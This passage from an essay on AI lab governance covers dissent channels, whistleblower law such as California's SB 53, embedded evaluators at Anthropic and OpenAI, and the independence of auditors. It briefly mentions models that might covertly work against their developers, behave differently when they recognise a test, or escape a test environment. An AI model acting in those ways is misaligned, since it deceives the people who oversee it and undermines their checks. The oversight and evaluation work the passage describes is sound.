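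Speed matters even more at a lab, because a review lasting 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, could still be going on when Anthropic published its next Risk Report. The ranking is also riskier, because a critic's complaint is often that her colleagues underrate the problem. If one of those colleagues does the ranking, her objection will get only a quick review, because that colleague thinks the problem is less serious than she does.

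#### The Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel since 1971. Secretary of State William Rogers set it up to hear well-reasoned dissent that would not otherwise reach him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017). It grew partly out of arguments over the Vietnam War.

Diplomats have sent almost nine messages a year on average, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the magazine of their professional association. Use has varied with the administration, from 75 messages in four years under President Carter to only 84 in the next twelve under Reagan and Bush (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). Diplomats may have felt safer under Carter or expected to be taken more seriously.

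The department has to answer every message, and its policy planning staff draft a substantive reply to each one, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021). But the Secretary can send a careful reply without reconsidering anything. The department had received more than a dozen messages over the previous year when The Foreign Service Journal (2022) asked the head of that staff for examples of messages that had led to policy changes. He said some messages had given leaders more confidence in changes they were already considering, and others had prompted a second look that didn't always lead to the change the writer wanted. He gave no example of a message reversing a settled policy.

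The magazine's 2023 article argues that messages have more influence than this suggests, because they can affect how leaders think about the same problem years later. That may be true but would be very hard to check. The historian Hannah Gurman takes the opposite view, that the channel "does more to pacify than empower dissenters". A former diplomat who quotes her in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) thought resigning was the most effective way to make his own dissent public.

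State Department rules forbid reprisals against people who use the channel and forbid sharing their messages with unauthorised people. Secrecy protects the writers, but it also keeps colleagues with the same doubts from learning about the messages. Two leaked messages, on President Obama's Syria policy and President Trump's first travel ban, fed a public debate. After the second, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that officials who disagreed should "either get with the program or they can go". A rule against reprisals doesn't reassure many people after a statement like that from the president's spokesman.

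#### NASA's technical authority

The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that the people who set the shuttle's technical requirements should not also be responsible for its cost and schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would own the requirements and rule on every request to waive them. NASA now has engineering and safety officers who report through a different chain from the programme's managers. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute moves up both chains, up to NASA's administrator if necessary.

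The arrangement had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off from parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Both men wrote their objections on the document that certified the flight. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't settle who was right about the risk.

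This case passes both tests. Two people said what they believed, and the person with the power to decide had to give them his reasons. Neither seems to have suffered for it, and Scolese became NASA's acting administrator in 2009. But they were among the most senior people in the agency, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would be treated. Harrison also found that NASA used only staff survey questions to measure how well its system for differing views worked, so nobody can say how often the arrangement changes a decision.

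A lab could copy the separation of duties. The head of evaluations would control the tests, report to the board, and have to sign off before a release, and the chief executive could overrule her only in writing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is less independent than this, because the company's leadership appoints its members. Setting these rules in advance might also prevent some disputes over authority. The separate funding would be harder to copy, because everyone at a lab ultimately depends on the company's success.

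### Protecting the person who objects

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

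1. A company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding pay or shares that an employee has already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

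All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer found that the letter gave few details, but acknowledged that the agreements may explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint to the *New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

The principles would cover a dispute like Ines's. William Saunders, who signed the letter, defines a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. An argument for 8% easily fits that definition. The four principles would keep a critic from losing her job or her shares, but none of them requires the company to answer her argument, so her colleagues could still ignore it.

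OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. In May 2024 the company had also released former staff from agreements not to criticise it, except where the agreement was mutual. That October, Anthropic committed not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

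These clauses apply to people who have left, but they can also reduce the influence of those who stay. The threat to leave, which Hirschman described, is less effective if managers know that a critic will have to leave quietly. Withdrawing the clauses restores some of that influence, though a researcher who hopes to work in the industry again may still keep her criticism mild.

The labs' own complaint procedures, described earlier, mostly cover breaches of their policies, so a critic who accepts that everyone followed the policy would have to seek legal protection instead.

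#### What California's law covers

Ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal conduct, as the signatories pointed out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some warnings about conduct that breaks no law. Its protections cover employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for disclosing information they reasonably believe shows a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

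The act defines such a risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

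| What the employee says | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| "We skipped a test that our published framework requires." | Yes, if the lab is large, because breaking its own framework violates the act |
| "This model keeps escaping its test environment, and people could die." | Probably, if she has evidence of a specific danger |
| "The report puts the risk at 2%, and it should be 8%." | Only if she can tie the difference to a specific and substantial danger, or show that the report is misleading |
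| "We shouldn't be in this race at all." | Probably not |

Ines would have trouble with the third row. She fears that somebody will use the model to shut down a hospital network. Because a person would be directing the attack, it might not count as a catastrophic risk under the act, however many patients died. She would also struggle to show that the report broke the act's ban on misleading statements, because the ban exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and her colleagues sincerely believe their 2% figure.

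The act also protects a researcher's disclosures only when they go to certain recipients: California's attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. So the act would protect a covered researcher who raises a qualifying danger with her manager, but it would not clearly protect her for discussing the same danger with METR.

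SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and inform their officers and directors of the disclosures at least once a quarter. It doesn't require them to reconsider their risk estimates. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that the office that protects federal whistleblowers calls it "untested" whether the law would protect a federal employee for using a dissent channel.

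### Why people leave a channel unused

When few people use a formal dissent channel, it can mean that all is well. The NRC says informal conversation settles the vast majority of its disagreements, and a lab where colleagues readily rerun each other's tests would have little need for a formal procedure. Harrison concludes that the number of objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so the count alone doesn't measure success.

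Fear is one bad reason people don't use formal procedures for disagreement. In the NRC's 2015 staff survey, about 15% of employees said they would not use its procedures, and 82% of those, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third thought using the procedures would harm a career, and about half didn't know whether it would.

The uncertainty may be harder to reduce than the fear, because it sustains itself. When only two or three people a year file an opinion, hardly anyone knows a colleague who has done it and prospered, so one bad story can shape what everybody expects. The NRC study argues for this reason that a perceived reprisal can do as much damage as a real one. It also found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, although many people who had used the procedures believed they had suffered for it.

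People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. The US Government Accountability Office asked staff at four health agencies why they had not reported possible political interference in scientific decisions. Some had feared retaliation, but others had not known how to report it or had assumed that their leaders already knew, according to RAPS's *GAO highlights lack of policies to combat political interference at health agencies*. The last reason is a particular danger in a drafting group, where several people can notice the same flaw and each assume that someone else has mentioned it.

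An employee who objects also takes all the risk, while the public gets nearly all the benefit. Suppose Ines thinks a formal objection has a one in ten chance of correcting the estimate and a one in five chance of damaging her career. Even if she is brave, she might reasonably save her objections for the worst cases.

POGO's *Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short, New Report Finds* recommends letting staff dissent anonymously, giving them an appeal, and publishing information on how they use the channel. Appeals and published information would probably make dissent feel less futile. Anonymity is riskier because, although it reduces fear, it can also make an objection easier to ignore, as the juniors found when an AI relayed theirs. A lab could let people raise a concern anonymously, then offer them protection if they choose to put their names to it.

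Staff can come to feel safer about speaking up. The share of NRC staff who thought it safe to do so rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with most of the gain before 2009. The agency was measuring and revising its procedures throughout, so we can't tell from the surveys which changes helped.

### A written minority view

A lab could also include its strongest internal disagreement in the risk report. Reviewers who rejected the final estimate would write a page giving their own figure, their main reason for it, and the evidence that would change their minds. The officers who approve the report would reply on the next page. Appeal court judges have long published dissents alongside the majority opinion.

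Two US regulators already use some of these protections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions and, if the filer asks, the main records. At the Food and Drug Administration's drug evaluation centre, an official who rejects the recommendation in a dispute must write a memo explaining why. Harrison reports that the centre's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible.

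A minority view would pass both tests, since the dissenters choose their own arguments and a named officer has to respond. It would also give outsiders information they now lack. In Anthropic's August report, for example, a paragraph from anyone who thought AI might already have doubled the pace of the company's research would have shown readers how close the judgment was.

Dated minority views would also create a track record. If Ines wrote that longer tests would reveal new abilities, the lab could run them and report the result. After several years, readers would know whether the dissenters' specific claims tended to hold up. They could also ask about a long run of reports without any minority view, because it would mean either that the staff agreed or that nobody dared to write one.

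The design could fail in several ways. The evidence behind an objection may be too sensitive to publish. Lawyers will worry that a plaintiff could quote the dissent after an accident, and managers may then pressure reviewers to settle their differences before publication. A dissenter with a public audience may exaggerate. And if writing down an answer helps people resist a wrong majority, it may also help them resist a right one, so a critic who has published an estimate of 8% could defend it long after the evidence has turned against it.

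A lab could reduce most of these problems by first trying signed minority views and written replies internally. Anthropic, for instance, could add both to the unredacted report it already circulates inside the company. This would take little work and reveal no secrets.

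## Independent reviewers with inside access

After losing Ines, her lab could bring in someone with similar skills who works for another organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI began doing something like this in the autumn of 2026. The embedded assessors can see much that outsiders can't, and the lab's managers can't deny them a promotion.

Outside evaluators mainly used to test finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst accidents could happen while only the lab's own staff are using a model, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. The danger also depends on how well the lab monitors its models, which tests of the model alone can't show. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

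### The agreements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access") that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

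Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

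- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two also have a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
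- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz approves of all four choices but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

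The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed public terms. The terms for Apollo come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Freely with pre-approved staff only | Published terms mention none |
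| What the lab can keep out of a report | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessors that the company published in September include time to fix problems before a report appears. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness in the monitoring that somebody could exploit. But labs release new models every few months, so after a long delay the report might describe a model that few people still use.

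METR says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the first large assessment at the company, METR's November report on AI-accelerated research. This right was broader than the one announced in October, perhaps because METR had started the work in August. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind them. METR had reported no important redactions from its exercise with four companies earlier in the year, beyond those it noted in the text.

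A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament therefore have to rely on METR's account of the evidence, much as they previously had to rely on Anthropic's.

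### How a reviewer compares with a dissenter

| | Internal dissenter | Embedded reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Believes her objection | Reports what she believes, but may agree with the lab |
| Dependence on the lab | Salary, shares and career | Often unpaid by the lab, but needs its permission to continue |
| Informal facts | Hears them from colleagues | Learns what staff may, and will, tell her |
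| Presence at the decision | Can object while colleagues draft | Often reports afterwards |
| Freedom to publish | Very little | Much more, subject to redactions |

People discounted the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments because objecting was their role. A reviewer's role is to say what she thinks, even when that is favourable. METR has agreed that the risk from Anthropic's current models is low, so Anthropic can't dismiss METR's criticisms by saying that it objects to everything. But reviewers aren't necessarily dissenters, and if METR's staff share the lab's assumptions, they may overlook the same time limit that everyone except Ines overlooked. To replace a dissenter, a lab would have to invite at least one reviewer whose estimates differ from its own.

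#### Pay and access

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but labs give it free use of their models, which also helps its other research. It depends on donors, and METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers computing costs. So a reviewer at either organisation can criticise a lab without risking her salary or shares.

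Her employer still has something to lose. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. OpenAI wouldn't need to revoke Transluce's access, which ends after six weeks. The two organizations plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes the first report. Transluce has one protection against this pressure, which is that it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

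#### What staff will tell a reviewer

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to staff, and none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to more people.

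Suppose Tomas works at OpenAI, isn't on the approved list, and knows about the time limit. He can't tell Apollo about it without OpenAI finding out that he wants to. After Korbak's dismissal, he may decide to let Apollo find the problem itself, even if he thinks OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissal.

If Tomas is on the list, he can talk to Apollo, but Apollo can publish what he says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction hardly matters for the time limit, which Apollo can look for in the test records. It would matter a great deal if Tomas said that managers had chosen the release date before reading the risk report, because Apollo might find no record of that and could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

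Embedded reviewers therefore work best at a lab that still has outspoken staff, which makes them a poor substitute for critics it has lost.

#### Timing and publication

METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, when the model it covered was already in use. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so the review probably improved the written record, but it came too late to affect the release. Ines could have objected while her colleagues were still drafting. An assessor who works in the building could also object at that stage, if the lab shows her the draft and somebody has to answer her comments. The published terms describe rights to investigate and report, but no right to delay a release.

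An independent reviewer may have better access to a company's leadership and board than most junior researchers do, though. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or straight to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings.

Reviewers are also much freer to publish than employees are, but the restrictions they do face cover the models outsiders know least about. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argued for embedded assessors partly on the grounds that some of the most severe risks arise from these models.

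### Critics who return as reviewers

When Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, he said he would soon join METR. A former employee can be an unusually good reviewer. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample and question framing. A former employee who had taken such a survey could also say how colleagues understood the questions and how much thought they gave them.

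But the people who know most about a lab are also the least independent of it. Benton would be judging the work of Evan Hubinger, his former manager, and of colleagues he respects. He might go easy on them, or he might be too hard on them because he left over his belief that AI companies are endangering everyone. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. After a year's wait, most of what a former employee knows about particular models would be out of date, but what he knows about how the lab handles bad news would not. METR could get some of the benefit of inside knowledge by letting a former employee advise on where to look while others write the conclusions.

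Replacing a lab's critics would take many such moves. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it dealt with a single question. But a reviewer who has learned how one lab's tests go wrong can look for the same mistake at other labs.

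### What governments have asked for

The labs chose these arrangements, and governments are beginning to ask for similar ones. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An internal safety team ensures that somebody has the job of asking about risk, but not that this person will disagree with anyone.

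The accord leaves much to the companies' good faith. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals show why this is dangerous. Senator Blumenthal wants Congress to make independent audits mandatory. Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

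How much these audits improve risk estimates will depend on what the auditors examine. The simplest kind checks compliance, meaning whether a company followed its own rules and the law. At Ines's lab, a compliance auditor would check whether staff ran every test in the safety framework, whether the right people approved the report, and whether the report's figures matched the records. The lab would pass, because the testers ran the test and the framework didn't say how long the model should have for each attempt.

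METR's May review found that a survey answer had been miscounted and that the survey itself was poor evidence. A careful compliance auditor could have caught the miscount by comparing the summary with the responses. But to recognize the second problem, the auditor would have to know how researchers misjudge their own productivity. Disagreements over whether a risk is 2% or 8% are nearly always about the quality of the evidence.

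Compliance audits could make a lab's framework worse by encouraging vaguer commitments, because a lab that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly fail an audit, unlike one that promises "at least 40 hours of testing by experts." Still, such audits would catch skipped tests and missing approvals, and employees who would otherwise have to report those breaches could save their credibility for harder questions.

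### When the lab chooses its own reviewer

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a reviewer picked by the lab will be too lenient. The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did.

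For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. METR and Transluce already meet one condition, because the labs don't pay them. They don't meet the others, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers and redactions prevent most outsiders from repeating the analysis. The auditors that companies hire under the accord may be closer to the old system in Gujarat, where the client chose and paid the auditor. A lenient auditor of AI companies would also be harder to catch, because a risk estimate can't be checked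 with a meter.

The Gujarat auditors often reported figures they should have known were false, and that description doesn't fit METR well. But honest experts can also lean towards whoever hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous the same offenders were. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those on the prosecution's side tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts about 80% of the prosecution's experts above the average expert for the defence. The gap was larger on the scale that required more judgment from the expert, and AI risk reports also require a great deal of it.

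These experts were paid by one side in a legal fight, whereas METR is unpaid and sees itself as working for the public. The bias should therefore be smaller at a lab, but it may not be zero, because a reviewer who shares an office with the people she reviews may start to feel like their colleague.

Selection can also distort the result even when every reviewer is unbiased. Suppose five qualified organisations would put a model's risk at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9%. Their average is 4%. If the lab invites the one whose past reports it found most sensible, it may well get an honest estimate of 1% or 2%.

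### How well the objection stands up

The labs don't seem to have sought the most lenient reviewers. METR has openly criticised Anthropic's reports and told the public about the redactions. The right to describe such limits is a safeguard, because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, and a parliamentary committee can ask for the evidence. In Gujarat's old system, auditors' reports gave readers no such warning.

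A lab has little reason to obstruct a reviewer who agrees that the risk is low. It would have a strong reason if, a week before an important release, she estimated the risk at 8%, and the company could then label many more facts confidential. This more worrying case hasn't come up yet, so METR's good record so far is weak evidence of what would happen.

Labs and governments could borrow more from Gujarat without waiting for that to happen. The companies could pay into a common fund, and somebody other than their managers could assign the reviewers. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April, when it gave its independent governance body a bigger role in external review, according to Signal and Syntax. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations can do the work and METR already reviews both companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal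 AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

If the tests were repeatable, a second reviewer with the same clearance could also redo part of METR's analysis from the unredacted evidence and publish only whether she reached the same answer. Competitors would learn no secrets, and Parliament would no longer have to rely on METR alone.
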